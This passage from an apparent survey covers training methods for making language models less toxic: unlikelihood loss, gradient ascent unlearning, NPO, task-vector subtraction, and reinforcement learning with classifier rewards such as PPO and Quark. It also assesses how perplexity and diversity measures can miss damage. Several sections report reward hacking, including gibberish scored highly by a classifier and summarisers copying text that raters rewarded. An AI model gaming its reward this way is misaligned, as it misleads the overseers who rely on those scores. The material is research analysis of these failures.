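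*Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) extended the loss to chatbots' self-contradictions, which a program can't find by matching words. The training data included 110,000 contradictory pairs of sentences from an existing dataset. Crowdworkers had tagged the sentences with the facts they stated, and the dataset's creators used these tags to infer which pairs were contradictory. The chatbot trained on consistent pairs with the ordinary loss and on contradictory pairs with the unlikelihood loss, which penalised every token of the second sentence.

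| Reply | Perplexity with ordinary training | With unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the earlier sentence | 12.5 | 248.9 |
| Neutral | 36.7 | 39.4 |
| Follows from the earlier sentence | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| Ordinary test conversations | 11.4 | 11.9 |

The average probability of each token in a contradiction fell about twentyfold, with little effect on other replies. The model also learned to use context. When the speaker disliked running, the perplexity of "I love running" rose from 25.5 to 226.9, but when the speaker liked running, it fell from 26.2 to 3.1. The effect was much weaker in full conversations, where the perplexity of contradictions rose only from 35.9 to 63.5.

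These results were encouraging because contradiction, like toxicity, often depends on a whole sentence. There is less evidence on toxic text itself, and it is less favourable. In the pretraining experiments by Korbak and colleagues, unlikelihood did worse than labels on both toxicity and language understanding. Those models were trained from scratch, so the comparison doesn't settle how well the loss would detoxify a model that has already been pretrained.

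### A push that fades and a push that doesn't

A cruder way to make text less likely is gradient ascent, which raises the loss −log p on the text instead of lowering it as ordinary training does. Researchers who want a model to forget part of its training data call this method gradient ascent unlearning. It is closely related to the unlikelihood loss.

Let z be the logits, let p be the probability of the unwanted token c, and let p_k be the probability of any other token k. Raising −log p is the same as minimising log p. Because ∂p/∂z_c = p(1 − p), the gradients are:

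| Quantity that training minimises | Gradient on the unwanted token's logit | Gradient on any other logit |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood: −log(1 − p) | p | −p · p_k / (1 − p) |
| Gradient ascent: log p | 1 − p | −p_k |

Both methods lower the unwanted token's logit and raise all the others. Multiplying either gradient ascent entry by p/(1 − p) gives the corresponding unlikelihood entry, so the two methods change the logits in the same direction and differ only in the size of the change.

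| Probability of the unwanted token | Push under unlikelihood | Push under gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Unlikelihood training and gradient ascent push equally hard against a token with a probability of 0.5. As the token becomes less likely, the unlikelihood push fades, while the gradient ascent push grows towards 1. At a probability of 0.01, gradient ascent pushes 99 times as hard, even though the token is already unlikely.

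The difference builds up quickly. With a vocabulary of two tokens, each starting at a probability of 0.5, and steps of size 1 applied directly to the logits, the unwanted token still has a probability of about 0.5% after 100 steps of unlikelihood training. After 100 steps of gradient ascent, its probability is about 1 in 10⁸⁶, and the gap between the two logits is still growing by 2 at every step. In a real model, the weights that produce one prediction also produce all the others, so driving one logit down without limit distorts the others.

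Unlikelihood has the opposite weakness, since it has little effect on tokens that are already unlikely. If a slur has a probability of 0.01 in some context, the gradient on its logit is only 0.01, the same as it would be when training on clean text in that context. The loss works best on tokens with high probability, such as the next word of a repetitive loop, and most toxic continuations are much less likely than that.

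### Gradient ascent on abusive replies

A few months before the unlikelihood loss appeared, He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, had applied gradient ascent directly to abusive text. They worked with small chatbots trained on three collections of conversations: technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, telephone calls from the Switchboard collection, and film subtitles. They wrote a list of 500 abusive replies, such as "you are stupid", and used this procedure:

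1. For each abusive reply, a search program looks for a message that makes the chatbot likely to give that reply.
2. The reply counts as a hit if the chatbot gives its words at least as much probability as it gives, on average, to the words of real replies.
3. For each hit, the training program takes a gradient ascent step on the abusive reply and an ordinary training step on a normal conversation.
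4. It repeats step 3 until the reply is no longer a hit.

They went through the list 20 times, searching for new messages each time. They then tested the chatbots on another 500 abusive replies. In some runs, they added 2,000 machine-written paraphrases to the training list.

| Conversations | Test replies hit: untreated | 500 examples | 2,500 examples | Perplexity: untreated | 500 examples | 2,500 examples |
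|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu support | 12.6% | 2.0% | 0% | 59.5 | 60.4 | 62.1 |
| Switchboard calls | 27.6% | 13.4% | 2.6% | 42.8 | 42.9 | 43.5 |
| Film subtitles | 36.6% | 12.2% | 6.0% | 70.8 | 77.9 | 74.1 |

Gradient ascent greatly reduced the hits without ruining the chatbots. The test was demanding because the search program looked for the worst possible message for each reply, but it was made easier by the many test replies that were close variants of the training ones (such as "you are so stupid"). The results therefore show that the effect carries over to new wordings of the same insults, but provide little evidence about other kinds of abuse.

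The stopping rule in step 4 ends training against a bad reply once that reply is unlikely enough. He and Glass set out to minimise the expected rate of bad replies. The gradient for that goal weights each bad reply by its current probability, so the push against a reply weakens as it becomes rare. In practice they trained on a fixed list of replies, which drops this weighting. Without the stopping rule, gradient ascent would push equally hard against a reply however rare it became.

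### How unlearning research met the same problem

Gradient ascent became a standard method a few years later, mainly for removing private or copyrighted text. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) used it on GPT-Neo, a family of open models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. They raised the loss on 200-token passages that the models had memorised.

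Jang and colleagues considered a passage forgotten, and stopped training on it, once the model was no better at reproducing it than at reproducing text it had never seen. This took only a few updates, and the larger models lost little or no general ability on nine benchmarks. Some scores rose. The largest model's biggest gain was on Lambada, a test of predicting a passage's last word, where accuracy went from 62.2% to 70.1%. But forgetting many passages at once did substantial damage, which they reduced by working through the passages in smaller groups. Their method suits a developer who knows exactly which passages to remove, whereas abuse can take any number of forms.

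In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested prolonged gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark built on biographies of 200 fictitious authors. A model first learns all the biographies and then has to forget some of them, ideally behaving as if it had never seen those authors. Under gradient ascent, the model briefly came closer to this ideal and then moved away from it. Its performance on everything else soon dropped to zero, and it began to write gibberish. Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse and trace it to the constant push on examples the model has already forgotten.

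Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), weakens the push as forgetting proceeds. Let r be the probability that the model now gives to an unwanted text, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning began. The loss is

(2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

where β is a setting above zero. Differentiating it gives the gradient ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start of training, r and W are both 1, so NPO's gradient is as strong as gradient ascent's. Suppose training then halves the probability of each token in a 20-token insult, so that r is about one in a million. W falls to 0.4 if β is 0.1, and to about 0.000002 if β is 1. As β approaches zero, W stays close to 1 and NPO approaches gradient ascent. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, a 2025 paper on unlearning, attributes NPO's stability to its loss having a lower bound. The NPO and unlikelihood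 losses are both bounded below by zero, while log p, the loss in gradient ascent, has no lower bound.

Both NPO and unlikelihood are therefore gradient ascent with a weight that shrinks. For unlikelihood, the weight depends on how likely a token is now, so a rare token is pushed down only weakly from the start. For NPO, it depends on how far the whole text's probability has fallen, so even a rare insult is pushed down strongly at first. This should suit toxicity better, but Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on a synthetic classification task and on TOFU, not on abusive text. On TOFU, they reported the first reasonable results for forgetting half of the authors or more, whereas earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth. Researchers have since used related methods to unlearn weapons-related knowledge.

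### Subtracting what toxic training adds

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, avoided running training backwards. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on toxic text with the ordinary loss, measured how each weight had changed, and moved the original weights in the opposite direction. If θ stands for the original weights and θ_toxic for the weights after fine-tuning, then

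τ = θ_toxic − θ

θ_new = θ − λτ

The difference τ is called a task vector, and λ sets how much of it to subtract. For small changes, τ points in the direction that lowers the loss on toxic text, so subtracting it raises that loss, much as gradient ascent does. But here λ and the length of τ fix in advance how far the weights move.

The toxic text consisted of online news comments with toxicity scores above 0.8. Ilharco and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to 1 and chose the largest one that kept perplexity on Wikipedia text within 0.5 of the original. They then had GPT-2 Large write 1,000 texts beginning "I don't care if this is controversial" and scored them with the open classifier Detoxify.

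| Treatment of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuning on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10¹⁰ |
| Subtracting a random vector | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Subtracting the toxic task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |

Subtraction removed five sixths of the toxic outputs and raised perplexity slightly. A random vector of the same size had no effect, so the vector's direction matters. The advantage over fine-tuning on non-toxic comments is less certain. Subtraction produced 8 toxic texts in a sample of 1,000, compared with 18 for fine-tuning, a difference only slightly larger than chance could explain. The texts also all started with the same prompt. On RealToxicityPrompts, subtraction also reduced toxicity, but plenty remained on the roughly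 1,200 hardest prompts.

Gradient ascent eliminated toxic output by destroying the model. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly would give a perplexity of about 50,000. A perplexity above 10 billion means the model was confidently wrong about ordinary text. The comparison with subtraction is somewhat unfair, because Ilharco and colleagues chose λ to limit the damage from subtraction but apparently put no such limit on gradient ascent. In a separate test on image classifiers, they blended the weights of models ruined by gradient ascent with the original weights. Some blends lost the target ability with even less harm to other abilities than subtraction caused. In that case, at least, gradient ascent caused damage by moving the weights too far rather than in the wrong direction.

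Subtraction worked better on larger models. It cut toxic outputs from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small and from 4.3% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Medium. The limit on perplexity may partly explain this. Fine-tuning on toxic comments raised GPT-2 Small's perplexity from 25.2 to 28.1 but hardly changed GPT-2 Large's, so the small model could probably tolerate less subtraction. By contrast, Wang and colleagues had found that training on clean text removed less toxicity from larger models.

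The trend did not always continue in later models. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that plain subtraction failed to reduce toxicity effectively in LLaMA-2-7B without harming reasoning and general knowledge. It attributes this to components that the toxic task vector shares with the vectors for other tasks. This is plausible, because a model trained on abusive comments also learns to write English sentences, and subtraction removes some of that ability along with the toxicity. The paper's method compares the toxic vector with those of seven models fine-tuned on unrelated material, including physics books and Roman novels, and subtracts only the part unique to the toxic vector. This lowered toxicity while preserving accuracy on the other tasks.

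### Examples, blame and counterweights

All of these methods require labelled examples of the unwanted text. Filtering for clean text also depends on labels. If a classifier wrongly rates a harmless dialect as toxic, a filter leaves that dialect out of the further training, while a method that trains against toxic examples pushes the model away from it.

Labels usually apply to a whole comment, so researchers also have to decide which of its tokens to penalise. The abusive replies that He and Glass trained against kept repeating words such as "you", "i" and "are", and gradient ascent made these words unlikely in normal conversation too. He and Glass therefore exempted a short list of common words, so that in "i hate you" only "hate" was penalised. In a related experiment on dull replies, every negative example contained the token that ends a sentence, so the model learned to avoid it and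 began to write long, ungrammatical replies. Exempting that token completely made the replies extremely short, so He and Glass reduced its penalty to a tenth.

Exempting common words from the penalty works for insults that contain an obviously hostile word. It doesn't help with "no one will help you", which was also on their list, because each word in it is harmless. Li and colleagues penalised every token of a contradiction, but their model still learned to separate good sentences from bad ones with the same words, because the consistent pairs showed those words in acceptable uses. For toxicity, the equivalent would be harmless sentences that closely resemble the abusive ones, which are harder to collect than random clean text.

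The consistent pairs also helped preserve the model's ordinary abilities. For the same purpose, Welleck and colleagues used ordinary training for half of their fine-tuning updates. In early trials, He and Glass found that they needed normal conversations as well, and gave them a tenth of the weight of the abusive replies for the Ubuntu chatbot but equal weight for the other two. Zhang and colleagues got their best results on TOFU by combining NPO with ordinary training on the authors the model was supposed to remember. Ilharco and colleagues relied on their perplexity limit instead. These safeguards protect only the kinds of text they cover, so a limit based on Wikipedia articles could miss damage to the model's handling of slang, dialect or heated but legitimate argument.

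## Reinforcement learning with a toxicity score as the reward

Reinforcement learning needs only prompts and a way to score the model's output, whereas every method described so far needs a collection of clean, labelled or toxic text to learn from. The model continues a prompt, a classifier scores the continuation, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring text more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The score applies to the whole continuation, so nobody has to decide which words of an insult to penalise.

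### The objective

Researchers had already used reinforcement learning to raise automatic scores in translation and summarisation. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied it to a large pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and later work on toxicity built on their method. Their reward came from a second model trained on human choices. People read a passage from a book with four possible continuations and picked the most positive or, in another task, the most vividly descriptive. After the positivity model was trained using 5,000 of these choices, people preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time.

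Training maximises

J = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, ρ)

KL(π, ρ) = E[log π(y|x) − log ρ(y|x)]

where

- x is a prompt and y is a continuation written by the model in training;
- r(x, y) is the reward, for example 1 minus the toxicity score of y;
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to y;
- ρ(y|x) is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives to y;
- E is the average over prompts and continuations;
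- β sets the strength of the penalty.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the new model favours text that the original found unlikely. The best possible model under this objective has a simple form:

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose the original model writes toxic text 2.6% of the time, and the reward is 1 for clean text and 0 for toxic text. With β at 0.5, perfect training multiplies the odds of toxic text by exp(−2), which lowers the rate to 0.36%. With β at 0.1, the rate falls to about 1 in 800,000. Even perfect training can't lower the rate to zero for any β above zero.

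A classifier scores finished text, so the training program can't trace the score back through each choice of word. Instead it relies on this identity:

∇E[r] = E[(r(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y|x)]

Here b is a baseline, such as the average reward. The program makes a continuation more likely if it scores above b, as in ordinary training, and less likely if it scores below b, by gradient ascent on its loss. Because the program trains on text the model has just written, this push against an insult weakens as the model produces it less often. Insults the model writes very rarely may never come up in training. Ziegler and colleagues used a version of this method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the model.

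Ziegler and colleagues also showed why the penalty matters. In a test that used an automatic classifier as the reward and no penalty, the model wrote gibberish such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated this text 99.97% likely to be positive.

A programming error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the model was trained to produce fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. The instructions had told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model learned to write only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem after it had finished. The same method can evidently train a model to produce offensive text as well as to avoid it.

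### Quark: sorting text into reward bands

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, replaced the signed updates of PPO with ordinary next-token training and control tokens. Their procedure for toxicity was as follows:

1. GPT-2 Large continues 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.
2. The Perspective API scores the continuations, which go into a pool.
3. The program sorts the pool by score and divides it into five equal bands.
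4. It puts a token in front of each example to mark the band.
5. The model trains on all five bands with the ordinary loss and a KL penalty.
6. The model writes new continuations with the best band's token in front of the prompt. These join the pool, and the program returns to step 2.
7. After training, the best band's token goes in front of every prompt.

Training took 8,000 updates of 128 examples, with 16 rounds of new text.

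Toxicity labels had barely worked when Gehman and colleagues added them to GPT-2, probably because nearly all documents had the same label. Quark used five equally common labels, so knowing the label could reduce the loss on a text by up to ln 5, or about 1.6. Its texts were only about 20 tokens long, so the maximum reduction per token was about 0.08, compared with about 0.0001 in the earlier experiment. Training therefore pushed the model much more strongly to use the labels.

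Lu and colleagues tested their model on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, and on prompts from a collection for story writers to see whether the effect carried over to them. They measured fluency by the perplexity of the output under a larger GPT-2.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Output perplexity | Distinct word pairs | Distinct word triples | Toxicity probability, story prompts |
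|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, untreated | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.3 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.610 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.363 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.6 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.590 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.0 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.050 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.156 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.3 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.048 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.5 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.018 |

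Under the equal-rate formula, Quark lowered the share of toxic continuations from about 2.9% to 0.14%, while DAPT lowered it only to 1.8%. The loss of fluency and diversity looks small.

The comparison with the older methods is less reliable than the one with PPO. Lu and colleagues ran PPO themselves but copied the figures for DAPT and the three steering methods from the 2021 paper on DExperts. They queried the Perspective API between January and May 2022, and the classifier may have changed since the earlier figures were produced. A different way of computing perplexity could also explain some of the gap in fluency. Quark's advantage over DAPT is too large to be easily explained by changes in the classifier, but its exact size is uncertain. PPO came close to Quark on every measure, so most of the improvement seems to come from optimising the score rather than from the bands.

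Other experiments by Lu and colleagues, on a separate set of prompts, show which parts of Quark matter:

| Version | Toxicity probability | Output perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.035 | 12.7 |
| No KL penalty | 0.031 | 13.3 |
| Train only on the best band | 0.014 | 21.9 |
| Original model writes all the training text | 0.183 | 12.5 |

Toxicity probability was about five times as high when only the original model generated the training text as it was with fresh text. In earlier work, one round of training on filtered self-generated text may have achieved less because the retrained model still makes mistakes of its own that never enter the training set.

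Training only on the least toxic band cut toxicity further but also reduced the share of distinct word pairs from 0.79 to 0.43, so the more toxic bands evidently helped keep the writing varied. The KL penalty made little difference, probably because Quark trains the model to imitate text it has already written, which makes it less likely to drift into gibberish.

The lower bands' tokens stay in the model, as with other labels. Text written with them became less toxic during training but remained more toxic than text written with the best band's token. Lu and colleagues suggested erasing these tokens before releasing a model, but acknowledged that this would not fully prevent misuse. They also showed that the method works in either direction by rewarding negative sentiment in a separate experiment, where the share of positive continuations after positive prompts fell from 99% to 28%.

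### A reward model designed to reduce identity bias

A model rewarded by the Perspective API can pick up the classifier's bias against harmless mentions of minority groups. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, tried to reduce this problem by building their own classifier. They started with BERT, a pretrained language model with 110 million parameters, and trained it on comments that people had labelled for Jigsaw. The classifier had six tasks:

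- decide whether a comment is toxic;
- identify the kind of toxicity, such as a threat or an insult;
- identify any gender mentioned;
- identify any religion mentioned;
- identify any race or ethnicity mentioned;
- identify any sexual orientation mentioned.

All six tasks shared the same BERT network, with a small separate output layer for each. Training the network to recognise identities was meant to make it less likely to treat them as signs of toxicity. Only the first task supplied the reward.

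The extra tasks raised the classifier's precision (the share of comments it called toxic that were toxic) from 0.83 to 0.89 and its recall (the share of toxic comments it found) from 0.71 to 0.90. There were fewer false alarms overall, but these figures cover all comments together, so they don't measure whether false alarms fell for comments about any particular group.

Faal and colleagues used PPO to fine-tune the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. The baseline b was the reward for the model's continuation when it always chose the most likely token. The program adjusted β during training to target a KL divergence of 18, whereas Ziegler and colleagues targeted 10 for positive sentiment. A divergence of 18 gives the model considerable freedom to change, since a typical 20-token continuation is then about 66 million times as likely under the new model as under the original, or about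 2.5 times as likely per token.

The Perspective API scored 20 continuations for each of 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic prompts:

| Method | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, untreated | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| DAPT | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
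| PPLM | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| DExperts | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

On toxic prompts, the estimated share of toxic continuations fell from 5.8% to 0.2%. This matters because Lu and colleagues reported results only for non-toxic prompts, and toxic prompts had been the hardest case for training on clean text.

The untreated GPT-2 scored much lower here than in Gehman and colleagues' original experiment, where its toxicity probability on toxic prompts was 0.88 and its expected maximum toxicity was 0.75. Drawing 20 continuations instead of 25 explains a small part of the gap. This could lower a toxicity probability of 0.88 to no less than 0.82, because any variation between prompts makes the drop smaller. Randomly sampling 2,000 prompts would add an error of only about 0.02 in either direction. Most of the remaining gap probably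 comes from changes to the Perspective API that Pozzobon and colleagues later documented.

The results for the competing methods are harder to accept. DExperts barely reduced toxicity probability here, although it had cut that probability from 0.52 to 0.13 in GPT-2 Large. PPLM made GPT-2 more toxic on non-toxic prompts. Faal and colleagues may not have found good settings for these methods on the small model. Those settings do not affect the comparison of GPT-2 before and after reinforcement learning, which shows a very large drop in toxicity.

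Faal and colleagues also used BOLD, a set of prompts from Wikipedia that mention people of different genders, races and religions. Untreated GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 0.45 for prompts about African Americans and 0.37 for prompts about European Americans. After training, both were 0.018. The highest figure for any group after training was 0.034, for Asian Americans, down from 0.37.

These figures show less toxic output after prompts about each group, but they don't measure whether the model still writes equally well about them, since a model that changed the subject would also score well. Perplexity gives some indirect reassurance, because it stayed close to the original model's for most groups and fell from 83 to 78 for African Americans, but it rose from 71 to 95 for religion. Faal and colleagues did not train a second model with an ordinary single-task classifier as the reward,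 so the effect of the identity tasks on the model's writing is unknown.

Removing the KL penalty did more damage here than in Quark. Given the prompt "I see a Black woman with", the untreated GPT-2 continued with a sexual description, while the fully trained model's continuation began with "a large family". The model trained without the penalty produced "a positive influence on the relationship with the relationship with the relationship". Other continuations from this model broke down into repeated fragments of words.

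### From toxicity scores to general preferences

In March 2022, two months before the Quark paper, OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same objective to GPT-3 with a much broader reward. The resulting models were called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to users' requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked the models' answers to other requests, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used PPO to train the language model to score well on the reward model, with a KL penalty and some ordinary training on pretraining text.

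Toxicity was now one of many faults that could lower an answer's ranking. During training, the researchers told contractors to put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding toxicity. They also let the model comply with harmful requests.

The researchers tested toxicity on 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, chosen to cover all levels of prompt toxicity evenly. In some tests they added an instruction to complete the sentence in a "polite, respectful, and unbiased manner", and in others they asked for offensive language. The table gives average Perspective API scores for the 175-billion-parameter versions. Each model wrote one continuation per prompt, choosing the most likely token at each step, so these scores are not comparable with the maximum over 25 attempts.

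| Instruction | GPT-3 | GPT-3 trained on example answers | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3. With an instruction to be respectful, its average toxicity score was 16% lower than GPT-3's, and Ouyang and colleagues reported about 25% fewer toxic outputs. The same instruction hardly changed GPT-3's toxicity. When told to be offensive, InstructGPT became much more toxic than GPT-3, and the difference was larger in the 6-billion-parameter versions (0.512 against 0.261).

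The reward favoured answers that did what people wanted, so general preference training had made toxicity depend on what the user asked for. Like labels, this made the model easier to misuse, but a user could now ask for toxic text in ordinary English. Ouyang and colleagues suggested future work on training a model to stay harmless despite a user's instructions.

Despite the KL penalty, preference training made the models worse at several standard tests, including reading comprehension. In a 1.3-billion-parameter version, raising the penalty's weight, β, to 100 times its usual value did not fix this, but mixing in enough pretraining text largely did. The penalty compares the two models only on the kinds of requests used in training, so the trained model can change on other requests without being penalized.

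### When the reward is also the test

Low toxicity scores are weaker evidence that a model is non-toxic if the model was trained to produce them. Suppose a classifier gives two harmless continuations toxicity scores of 0.1 and 0.6, and the second scores higher only because it is in African American English. If the reward is 1 minus the score and β is 0.1, training to the ideal model lowers the odds of the second continuation relative to the first by a factor of exp(5), or about 150. An insult that the classifier scores at 0.1 gains as much as the first continuation. Testing the model with the same classifier would count both changes as improvements.

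Filtering with a classifier is circular in the same way, but it can only select from existing text. Reinforcement learning repeatedly generates text and moves the model towards whatever scores best, so it can find classifier mistakes that ordinary writing rarely triggers. The gibberish that scored 99.97% positive is an extreme example, and more fluent examples would be harder to notice.

Quark is the clearest example in detoxification of a method whose reward and main toxicity results come from the same source, the Perspective API. Lu and colleagues therefore also asked people to compare its output with that of each other method, using 100 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and two continuations per model. Raters judged Quark less toxic than untreated GPT-2 in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. Quark tied with both DAPT and PPO, with 12% each way. The paper states that people found Quark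 less toxic than every other method on both these prompts and a set of story prompts, but that was true only of the story prompts, where Quark led DAPT by 16% to 10% and PPO by 15% to 8%.

Quark's advantage over DAPT may still be real despite the tie. At the rates estimated from the API's scores, 200 continuations would include only three or four toxic ones from DAPT and probably none from Quark, too few for raters to distinguish the methods reliably. When Wang and colleagues evaluated training on self-generated text, they asked people to rate the worst continuation for each prompt. That check would have been more sensitive for Quark too, though it would still miss insults that the API failed to detect.

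Faal and colleagues' result is more convincing in this respect, because they used their own classifier for the reward and the Perspective API for the final scoring. A model that had only learned to exploit peculiarities of the first classifier should not have done so well on the second. But the two are only partly independent and may share some mistakes, because Jigsaw developed the Perspective API and also published the comments and labels on which Faal and colleagues trained their classifier. For InstructGPT, human ratings on 1,729 prompts agreed with the API. People found it less toxic than GPT-3 when both had the respectful instruction, and about equally toxic without it.

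Judging a model by toxicity alone can also be misleading. Of the models Ouyang and colleagues compared, people rated the version trained only on example answers as the least toxic. They also liked its output least and thought it followed least well from the prompt, perhaps because its continuations were often very short or broken.

Ziegler and colleagues compared a classifier with human choices as a source of reward, for positive sentiment rather than toxicity. They trained one model to maximise the score of a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, and another on 5,000 human choices. People preferred the second model's continuations for 77% of passages. The comparison somewhat favoured the second model, because the judges came from the same pool of workers as the people whose choices trained it.

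Human judgements can also be a poor target. In the same paper, Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 human choices to train GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. The trained models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Workers still preferred these summaries to ones written by people, by 96% to 4% for Reddit and 84% to 16% for news. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some workers mainly checked for copied sentences, which was a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate.

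## The cost in perplexity, fluency and diversity

Researchers usually reported that detoxification preserved quality, but they measured quality in five ways, each of which can miss some kinds of damage.

| Measure | What the researcher does | Damage it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out perplexity | Has the detoxified model predict unseen human-written text | Poor writing, or the loss of a rare subject |
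| Output perplexity, often reported as fluency | Has a larger model predict the detoxified model's output | Bland or repetitive writing |
| Distinct word sequences, reported as diversity | Counts the different words, word pairs or word triples in the continuations of one prompt and divides by the total number of words | Nonsense, or a narrow range of subjects |
| Human ratings | Asks people to judge short continuations | Lost abilities that a short text doesn't call on |
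| Accuracy on other tasks | Sets the model exam questions or reading tests | Anything outside the tests |

### Predicting human text

Gehman and colleagues measured perplexity on unreleased, held-out text from WebText, GPT-2's training collection. They applied each detoxification method during the test, so they put the non-toxic label in front of every document for the model trained with labels.

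| Model | Perplexity, all test text | Change | Perplexity, non-toxic part | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, untreated | 18.04 | – | 20.25 | – |
| DAPT on non-toxic text | 18.57 | +2.9% | 20.79 | +2.7% |
| DAPT on toxic text | 18.53 | +2.7% | 20.78 | +2.6% |
| Labels | 18.91 | +4.8% | 20.81 | +2.8% |
| Vocabulary shifting | 19.00 | +5.3% | 21.38 | +5.6% |

They concluded that the drop in toxicity "does not come at the cost of weakening the language model". This is nearly right for average prediction. A 2.9% rise in perplexity adds 0.029 to the loss per token, about a tenth of the difference in loss between the 126-million and 357-million-parameter models that Wang and colleagues trained.

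The copy of GPT-2 trained on toxic text is evidence against reading that conclusion more broadly. It writes far more toxic text than the copy trained on clean text, yet their held-out perplexities differ by only 0.04. Other large changes in what the models write could easily have had just as little effect on perplexity.

The similar increases also suggest that perplexity rose mostly because of further training, not because toxicity was removed. The labels are consistent with this explanation. Gehman and colleagues used a random sample of documents for that model, and its perplexity rose about as much as the others' on the non-toxic part of the test text. Its additional increase came from the rest of the test text, where the non-toxic label was sometimes wrong.

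### How bland text can look fluent

Output perplexity rewards predictable writing. Suppose two models continue the prompt "The bus was late, so", and a larger model gives each of their words these invented probabilities:

| Continuation | Probability of each word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| I waited and waited and waited | 0.2, 0.2, 0.25, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Marta split a taxi with strangers | 0.001, 0.01, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.05 | 20.9 |

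Most readers would probably prefer the second sentence, but its perplexity is eight times as high. Repetition lowers the first sentence's perplexity because the larger model soon assigns a high probability to another "waited".

A model that wrote the first sentence in all 25 attempts would still have an output perplexity of 2.6. The diversity measure would detect this repetition, because the 150 words would contain only three different word pairs, giving a score of 0.02. It would not detect a model that always wrote about buses but used different words each time.

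Diversity scores also have a ceiling. A 15-word continuation contains only 14 word pairs and 13 triples, so even if nothing repeats, it can't score above 0.93 for pairs or 0.87 for triples. Untreated GPT-2 Large scores 0.85 on both, close to the limit for triples. The scores measure only repetition, so random words would score about as well as good prose.

Scores for distinct pairs and triples of words can miss a loss of variety in subject matter. In an experiment on sentiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on positive film reviews, and the resulting model tended to turn every text towards films. It still scored 0.86 for distinct pairs and 0.85 for triples, slightly higher than untreated GPT-2's 0.84 for both.

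Output perplexity rose from 29.3 to 64.3, but the film model didn't necessarily write bad English. The larger model used to measure perplexity had been trained on general web text, so it assigned a low probability to a sudden turn to films. Output perplexity can therefore rise because of a change in style or subject as well as clumsy writing.

A few broken texts can also greatly raise the average perplexity. If 99 continuations have a perplexity of 25 and one has a perplexity of 5,000, the mean is about 75. Liu and colleagues traced PPLM's poor fluency in the sentiment experiment to occasional such texts.

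### The comparison that set the standard

Later comparisons usually followed the detoxification experiment by Liu and colleagues. They used each method to generate the usual 25 continuations per prompt for 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, except PPLM, which they tested on only 1,000. All the methods started from GPT-2 Large. Besides toxicity, they reported the perplexity of the output under GPT-2 XL and measured diversity by distinct words, word pairs and word triples.

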